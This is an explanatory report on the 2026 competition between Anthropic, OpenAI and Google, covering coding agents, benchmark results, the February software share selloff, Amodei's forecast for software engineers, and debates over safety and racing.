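Wu's knowledge of why Claude Code succeeded is valuable to a competitor, but OpenAI had mostly caught up before she arrived, since its agents had reached 20 million users in August. Well-known people also joined Anthropic, including Karpathy, whose posts had helped make coding agents famous over the holidays. He joined in 2026 to work on using Claude to improve the training of later Claude models.

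### Google's models and coding tools

Google had a different problem from OpenAI. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had better general scores than Claude Opus 4.5, yet programmers talked about Claude. Opus 4.5 was ahead at repairing software, which fits that preference. Programmers who leave an agent alone for half an hour also care whether it follows instructions and keeps its changes small, which no general index measures directly.

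Google already had its own coding tools when Claude Code took off over the holidays. It had released Antigravity well before then, on the same day as Gemini 3 Pro. Antigravity is a code editor in which the user can assign tasks to agents and review their work. Programmers who preferred the terminal could use Gemini CLI.

Antigravity's quotas frustrated some of its keenest users, including the Ultra subscriber who left for Claude Max. Anthropic's customers also complained about limits, but often because they wanted more of a model they considered the best. A Google subscriber who thought Claude was better at coding had less reason to accept a smaller quota.

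Google could reach people without winning over programmers. It had already put Gemini into Search, and by July it had launched Gemini Spark, an always-on assistant that takes instructions through Gmail. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would support a new version of Siri, so someone who asks Siri to find a restaurant may use a Google model without knowing it. Such agreements bring Google a very large audience but do little to persuade software companies to choose Gemini for their engineers.

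Google could also afford to wait. In February 2026 Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, about twice as much as in 2025, and its profits of more than $34 billion a quarter would help pay for it. Anthropic and OpenAI had to keep persuading investors to cover their costs, so a year of disappointing sales of coding tools would have endangered either of them but not Google.

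### Google as Anthropic's shareholder and supplier

When a company pays for Claude instead of Gemini, Google loses a sale but can still make money in three ways. If the customer buys Claude through Google's cloud, Google keeps part of the price. Anthropic also runs some of its models on Google's chips, so more use of Claude brings Google's computing business more revenue. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of these chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Finally, Google owns Anthropic shares, which rise in value when Anthropic does well.

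The shareholding alone could be worth more than years of sales of a coding tool. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $1.5 trillion at the IPO. An investor who held 1% of the company in February would have gained about $11 billion, or somewhat less because Anthropic issued new shares in between.

Google's managers still had reasons to want Gemini to win. As a shareholder, Google gets only part of Anthropic's gains, but it keeps all the profit from its own products. Chips that Google rents to Anthropic can't run Gemini at the same time. And if programmers get used to Claude, their employers may later choose it for other work, including work that Google now does for them. But Google had less to lose from Claude Code's success than OpenAI did, which may be one reason it reacted less dramatically.

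By the spring, according to Asplund, OpenAI was also buying computing power from Google and could offer its models through Google's cloud, so Google was earning money from both of its main rivals.

### Had Google fallen behind or chosen another course?

By the summer of 2026, some observers thought Google had dropped out of the contest. Romero pointed to a disappointing developer conference, slower releases than its competitors', and the departure of several leading researchers from Google DeepMind, its AI lab. Google released Gemini Flash 3.6 on 21 July, and he called its score on the Artificial Analysis index unacceptable for a company like Google.

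Romero thought Google had withdrawn on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic were betting that coding agents would soon automate AI research. Romero believed that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, doubted this was the right way to AGI and preferred world models, which learn to simulate how the physical world behaves. For example, a language model might predict the next word in a description of a falling glass, while a world model would predict where the glass and its contents would go. Google could fund such a long-term project from its advertising business.

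Romero called his theory "informed speculation" and acknowledged that Google had not confirmed it. The evidence he listed fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that Google was falling behind. Researchers may leave a company because they dislike the direction it has chosen, or because it is falling behind in the direction they wanted. Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, so a weak score for one of them is little evidence of how good Google's best model could be. Google would also have had little reason to launch Gemini Spark if it had given up on agents.

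Later events suggested that Google had not left the race. It released Gemini 4 in the autumn. By October, AI was writing most of Google's production code, although a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google said at the time that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Romero had thought Google rejected this approach. Google may have been investing in world models as well, but it had fallen behind in coding agents for part of the year and was trying to catch up.

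### The best public models in late 2026

By November 2026 the leading public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Opus 4.5 and the models it had competed with a year earlier were long out of date.

In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index. Opus 4.5 had scored 70 a year earlier, but the firm has since changed the tests in the index, so the lower score does not mean that Claude got worse. When Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

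The research group Epoch AI found that the OpenAI and Anthropic models were roughly tied on its own index of benchmarks. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it then gave six recent models tasks from its staff's everyday work and graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The benchmarks had not shown that difference, much as SWE-bench had not shown why people liked Opus 4.5 so much. Epoch's tasks came from a single research organisation, though, and a bank or a game studio might have found a different gap.

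None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor's analysis of a data centre.

Google tracked Gemini's progress with an internal index of capabilities. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the earlier trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and greater investment in the organisation. A higher score can show that Gemini had improved, but not whether it had caught up with Claude or GPT.

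## Was Anthropic winning? The arguments made in early 2026

People who argued in early 2026 about whether Anthropic was winning often meant different things by "winning". A company can have the fastest-growing revenue but still earn less than a rival, and the best model doesn't always attract the most users. The table lists seven meanings and which company led on each around the start of February.

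| Meaning of "winning" | Who was ahead |
|---|---|
| Best general model | No clear leader; Gemini 3 Pro had led a broad index in November |
| Best product for programmers | Claude Code by reputation, though OpenAI's coding models scored higher on Terminal-Bench |
| Most users | OpenAI |
| Most revenue | OpenAI, with more than twice Anthropic's run rate at New Year |
| Fastest revenue growth | Anthropic |
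| Most capital | Google |
| Best placed to automate AI research | Disputed |

### The case for Anthropic

On 7 January, Axios said the excitement over Claude Code showed that the race was not only between Google and OpenAI. Alberto Romero, who had deleted ChatGPT a few days before, went much further on 21 January in *How the Businessmen Lost the AI Race* (Romero, 2026). He noted that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were at that week's World Economic Forum in Davos and Sam Altman was not. After watching Amodei and Hassabis talk on a panel there, Romero thought he had recognised a fundamental shift in the industry.

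Five days later, Romero (2026) summed up the argument in *Weekly Top Picks #111*. He wrote that the winners were scientists who had reluctantly built companies to do research, by which he meant Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the losers were entrepreneurs who had taken up research to build companies. He was judging the companies' leaders and their motives, not their sales or audiences, and he did not put Anthropic ahead of Google.

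Amodei had said nearly the same thing on the panel. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he described Anthropic and Google as companies "led by researchers who focus on the models" and predicted that such companies would succeed. He runs Anthropic, so he was not a neutral judge. The distinction is also less clear than it sounds, because OpenAI began as a research lab too, and DeepMind belongs to a company that earns most of its money from advertising. Hassabis credited Google's recovery partly to regaining a "startup mentality" and putting new models into products faster, which seem more like business improvements than scientific ones.

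*Anthropic Is Quietly Winning the AI Race* (Herman, 2026), published on 23 January by a little-known blogger in Montreal, made the claim most plainly. Herman used "winning" to mean that Anthropic was doing the most interesting things with AI, which is a subjective judgment.

On 5 February, O'Laughlin and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, the firm that estimated Claude Code's share of GitHub commits, predicted that Anthropic would "dramatically outgrow OpenAI" in revenue. They reasoned that an AI company's revenue depends on how much computing it can get. By their count of data centres under construction, Anthropic would add as much capacity as OpenAI over the next three years, while several of OpenAI's sites were running late. Adding the same amount would make the smaller company grow faster in percentage terms, but would not by itself make it the larger one. O'Laughlin and colleagues were also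 keen users of Claude Code, and they admitted in the same article that they had recently been wrong about Microsoft's revenue. Their forecast turned out well, since Anthropic passed OpenAI's run-rate revenue in April.

Also on 5 February, The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic Tanked the Market and Pulled Ahead of Its Rivals* (2026) quoted Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calling Claude's viral moment "the most important thing that's happened in AI since ChatGPT's launch". O'Laughlin and colleagues made the same comparison. Millions of people learned from ChatGPT that they could talk to a computer, and a smaller number learned from Claude Code that they could give it work to do. The comparison is about the product's importance and is weak evidence of which company would benefit most. OpenAI kept its lead in users for more than three years after ChatGPT came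 out, but Google's models had caught up with OpenAI's by late 2025.

In *How Claude Reset the AI Race*, the journalist John Herrman explained why coding mattered so much. Many people used chatbots for searching, advice and writing, but managers and employees had struggled to make AI productive at work. Herrman called programming the clearest exception. If he was right, AI companies were now competing over the one kind of work where business customers already knew what they were paying for. Anthropic had specialised in that work for years.

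A newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026) links to a Reuters story, also of 5 February, about Google going from laggard to leader and pulling ahead of OpenAI. So two major news organisations put different companies in front on the same day.

### Users, money and loyalty

The most obvious objection to the claim that Anthropic was winning was the size of OpenAI's audience. ChatGPT had nearly 900 million monthly users on mobile devices alone, more than Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Alibaba's models combined, according to Sensor Tower figures in the Journal's article, reproduced in *How Anthropic Tanked Equity Markets And Surpassed AI Competitors* (Low, 2026). Anthropic's supporters could reply that few of those people paid. The same article cites Ramp's finding that nearly 80% of its customers' API spending in January went to Anthropic, but it also mentions broad surveys in which OpenAI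 had more business users. These findings can be compatible if many companies gave their staff ChatGPT and spent much more on Claude for their programmers.

Google's money was a harder objection to answer. At Davos the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, asked Amodei whether independent AI companies could survive until they earned enough revenue. He replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold each year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. These figures are close to the company's year-end run rates, with the last rounded up from $9 billion.

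Amodei said it would be "crazy" if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the same pace, but by the end of October 2026 its annualized revenue had grown ninefold. Customer spending had settled much of the question Minton Beddoes raised. Anthropic still needed more than $100 billion from investors that year, while Google could pay for its AI largely out of profits.

Customers might also find it easy to leave. A programmer can install a rival agent in a few minutes, and the new agent can read a project's standing instructions because they are ordinary text. O'Laughlin and colleagues unintentionally strengthened this objection when they argued that traditional software companies had kept customers because moving data was difficult, staff had learned the interface, and each program was connected to others. Agents weaken all three, since an agent can move the data, work without the interface and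 write new connections. A customer could use Codex in the same way to move everything out of Claude Code.

The counterargument is that people become attached to a tool they know how to use. Herrman quotes Karpathy's list of things programmers now had to master, including subagents, prompts, memory, permissions, plug-ins, skills and hooks. Some of that knowledge applies to any agent, but much of it is specific to how one model behaves and how one harness is configured. A large company also has to approve a new supplier before its engineers can use it. Workato's engineers, for example, still used Claude Code far more than Codex in July. But some developers promptly cancelled their subscriptions in January when Anthropic blocked OpenCode.

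Any lead could also be brief. Investors, executives and researchers told the Journal that the winner in one week or month might fall behind in the next. In late February Axios described Claude as dominant "for now", with rivals scrambling to catch up. On 30 April, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) recounted that OpenAI had seemed unstoppable until the autumn, then Google became the company to beat, and by spring Anthropic had taken over. The release of GPT-5.5 the previous week had put OpenAI back among the leaders.

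Romero's opinions changed almost as fast. In or before November 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Is Winning on Every AI Front* gave neither OpenAI nor Anthropic a chance. In January he named Anthropic and Google as the winners, and by the summer he was writing that Google was out of the race. In *Elon Musk, Kingmaker*, he thought a deal with Musk's SpaceX had shifted the contest in Anthropic's favour. He may have been right each time about who was ahead, but any of these articles, read as a long-term forecast, would soon have needed revising.

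Even the improvement that made Claude Code famous was not Anthropic's alone. Willison wrote on 4 January that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together marked the point at which many harder coding problems became solvable. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, also credited both models, but thought that Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness mattered more. (Both date the change to November, though GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December.)

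One reply is that Anthropic worked fast enough to regain any lead it lost. *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company had roughly 2,000 employees and said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January. That is about one a day, although Anthropic did the counting and a small feature counts as much as Cowork. Amodei gave a different reply, that no company had to win outright. In the February interview that Alberto Romero summarised, he expected three or four companies to last, as in cloud computing, because entering the market is so expensive and each company's models are good at different things.

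The last objection was that most of the talk about Claude Code was among programmers. In *It’s official*, Montalenti found more than 1,000 mentions of it in stories submitted to Hacker News between 1 January and 15 February, up from 100 in a six-week period the previous spring, but Hacker News is a site for programmers. David Hsu, chief executive of the software company Retool, told Olson in January that the bigger story would be how far the tool spread beyond software engineers, who are a tiny fraction of American workers.

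O'Laughlin and colleagues called coding a "beachhead" and argued that the world's more than 1 billion information workers mostly follow the same steps as a programmer, who reads something, thinks about it, writes something and checks it. By their figures, an American office worker costs $350 to $500 a day and an agent $6 to $7, and they estimated that the agent would return 10 to 30 times its cost. That would require the agent to take over roughly 15% to 45% of the worker's day, and the estimate doesn't count the time the worker spends checking the results.

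The comparison with programming is weakest when it comes to checking the work. Hassabis said at Davos that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their results can be verified, while a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. The hotel's booking site had 48 tests to show the agent whether its repair worked, but a lawyer has no such test for whether a contract will protect the client in five years.

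### The February fall in software shares

On Friday 30 January Anthropic released plug-ins that prepare Cowork for particular kinds of work, such as contract review, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell software and information to professionals fell sharply. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that some investors considered Anthropic the main cause.

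| Company | Business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database and software | nearly 18% during the day |
| RELX | Legal and scientific information | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and tax information | about 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | 2.8% |
| S&P 500 | Large American companies | 0.84% |

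Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment firm Schroders, said that AI threatened the practice of charging for software per user. Suppose a law firm pays a software company $100 a month for each of its 100 lawyers. If AI agents allow 60 lawyers to do the same work, the software company loses 40% of its revenue from the firm, even though the firm still likes the software.

Press estimates of the losses differ widely. Axios counted $285 billion for the one day, and Parmy Olson gave $300 billion for the week. The headline of Nolan (2026) was *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*. Quartz also reported a loss of more than $1 trillion, but for big technology companies in a broader decline. The smaller figures better reflect what happened on 3 February.

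The plug-ins probably caused much of that day's fall in legal companies' shares. RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell first, and companies with large legal businesses lost far more than the market. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* points out that the plug-ins threatened Thomson Reuters' software for automating lawyers' work, which the company was counting on for growth, more than its legal database.

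But Thomson Reuters shares had been falling long before then. They lost about 22% of their value in 2025 and another 33% by 3 February. Shares worth $100 at the start of 2025 were worth about $64 on the morning of 3 February and $52 when Reuters published its story, so only about a quarter of the loss came on that day. A bank had also cut its target price for the shares from C$300 to C$190 that week. For the software industry as a whole, Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the decline from September, when a large fund of software shares began to fall. The fund was down 35% by 23 February.

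Some of the other losses had separate causes. The French advertising company Publicis fell more than 9% after announcing its results. Parmy Olson doubted it made sense to attribute a market rout to a single trigger, and a fund manager, Mike Archibald, told Reuters that the market sometimes "shoots first and asks questions later".

A similar problem arose later in February, when IBM lost roughly $40 billion in market value in one day. Anthropic had published a blog post about using Claude Code to translate COBOL, an old programming language still common on IBM's mainframes, into modern languages. Analysts objected that modernising a mainframe involves much more than translating code. A widely discussed research report from Citrini had also come out that day, so the blog post may not have been the only cause.

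Executives disagreed about whether the fear was justified. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the panic "illogical", while the head of the investment firm Franklin Templeton saw a real long-term threat to software companies. Nvidia's customers were buying its chips to build AI, so Huang had reason to calm them.

Anthropic soon began working with some of the companies whose shares had fallen. At an event on 24 February, it announced that Cowork would connect to LegalZoom, DocuSign and Salesforce, according to the Law Gazette. Thomson Reuters' chief executive joined a customer panel there. LexisNexis, which belongs to RELX, said it was adding Anthropic's legal plug-in to its own product.

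Software shares began to recover after 23 February but fell again, and in April the fund reached its lowest level since November 2023. Even then, Advisor Perspectives saw the danger much more clearly in investors' mood than in the companies' accounts. By 6 October the shares had reached their highest level of the year, helped by a sharp rise in expected profits, and several analysts thought investors had largely overestimated the threat (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). In late November software shares had performed about as well over the year as chip shares (هيربرت, 2026, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Financial Times).

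The fall in share prices is weak evidence that Anthropic was winning. Investors feared that AI agents would replace office software, and an agent from OpenAI could do that as well as one from Anthropic. But the fall does show how closely investors were watching Anthropic, since a set of plug-ins and a blog post were enough to alarm them.

### Amodei's forecast for software engineers

At Davos, Amodei said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from models doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end", which would be between about July 2026 and January 2027. He prefaced the forecast with "I think, I don't know".

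Amodei cared about coding partly because it was the first step towards automating AI research. Even a small lead might become permanent if each model helped to build the next in a loop that needed little human help. He acknowledged that AI could not speed up some parts of the loop, such as making chips. Hassabis thought the loop might work for coding and mathematics, but he wasn't sure it could run entirely without human help unless AI was already as capable as people. If the loop still needs people, a lead that lasts only weeks matters much less in judging who is winning.

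Part of the forecast was nearly true when he made it. Some of Anthropic's engineers were already telling him they no longer wrote code. Boris Cherny said Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code, according to Fortune (2026), and wrote elsewhere that the share was "pretty much 100%". Fortune also reported in February that Spotify's best developers had written no code since December. Fowler described writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming.

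All of these people still worked as engineers. Fowler had since created plenty of software by directing AI. Ryan Dahl, who created the programming tool Node.js, said in January that "the era of humans writing code is over", but added that software engineers still had work to do. Malte Ubl said his main job was now telling AI what it had done wrong. Amodei's engineers edited the model's code and did "the things around it". The job had changed from writing code to deciding what to build and checking the result, and some found it more tiring. Steve Yegge, a veteran engineer, wrote that he fell asleep suddenly after long sessions with AI.

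Measurements of the tasks agents can complete alone also suggested that Amodei's schedule was ambitious. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which an AI agent succeeds about half the time. O'Laughlin and colleagues cited its finding that this length doubled every four to seven months. They considered 4.8 hours enough to reorganise one part of a program. If agents could manage tasks of that length in January, it would take about three doublings before they could complete half of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. That is 12 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one.

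By early December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei's "end to end" prediction had not come true, though several weeks of the period remained. Google's engineers were still involved in most code changes in October, and the large GitHub study had found that releases of finished software rose far less than the amount of code. Amodei was right about how quickly programmers would let AI write their code, but he seems to have underestimated how much of their job was work other than writing code.

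### Safety and the race

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company around AI safety. Its success revived an old argument about whether such a company should try to lead.

Supporters say a leading lab can influence the others. In May 2025 Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform, described a "race to the top" in which the company pushed other labs to improve safely, as Fortune (2025) reported. If a bank refuses to buy a model that leaks customers' data, every supplier has a reason to fix its leaks. Cherny told Fortune in January that Anthropic's mission appealed to companies worried about security and compliance. Safety research can also improve the product directly. Anthropic pioneered a method in which AI systems check a model's answers against principles written by people, and executives told the Journal that this had made the company's models safer and sped up their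 development.

The same example can support the critics, who worry that a safety company in the lead makes everyone move faster. Anthropic's gains had already pushed OpenAI to shift its effort from video to agents in March. Amodei also admitted in February that Anthropic was "not perfectly good" at stopping some competitors from using its models internally, so a better Claude could help rivals build their own models.

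The Journal reported that Anthropic delayed releasing its models to the public in 2022 because it feared starting an arms race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway, with Anthropic behind. Anthropic's supporters can conclude that a company that holds back alone loses influence and achieves little, though critics can reply that Anthropic then joined the race it had wanted to avoid.

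Amodei and Minton Beddoes had a short version of this argument at Davos. He said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline, in which human-level AI was perhaps five to ten years away, and she answered, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei said this was impossible while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. This account left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, whose leaders were not on the stage. Hassabis also favoured a slightly slower pace but thought it would require coordination.

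In February Anthropic softened the central commitment in its safety policy because its rivals had no such limits, according to Axios. Tecnológico de Monterrey, a Mexican university, reports that several experts thought pressure from Washington might also have contributed. Either explanation fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top, in which the leader is supposed to raise its rivals' standards to its own.

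The evidence from that month's Pentagon dispute was more mixed. Anthropic kept its two restrictions on military use at considerable risk to its business, so being ahead had not made it give up all its principles. But Romero reported that the other three AI companies working with the Pentagon had been more accommodating, which suggests that Anthropic had little influence over them on this question. Romero, who had chosen Claude and Gemini over ChatGPT in January, published *Why You Can't Trust Anthropic Anymore* (2026) on 17 April.
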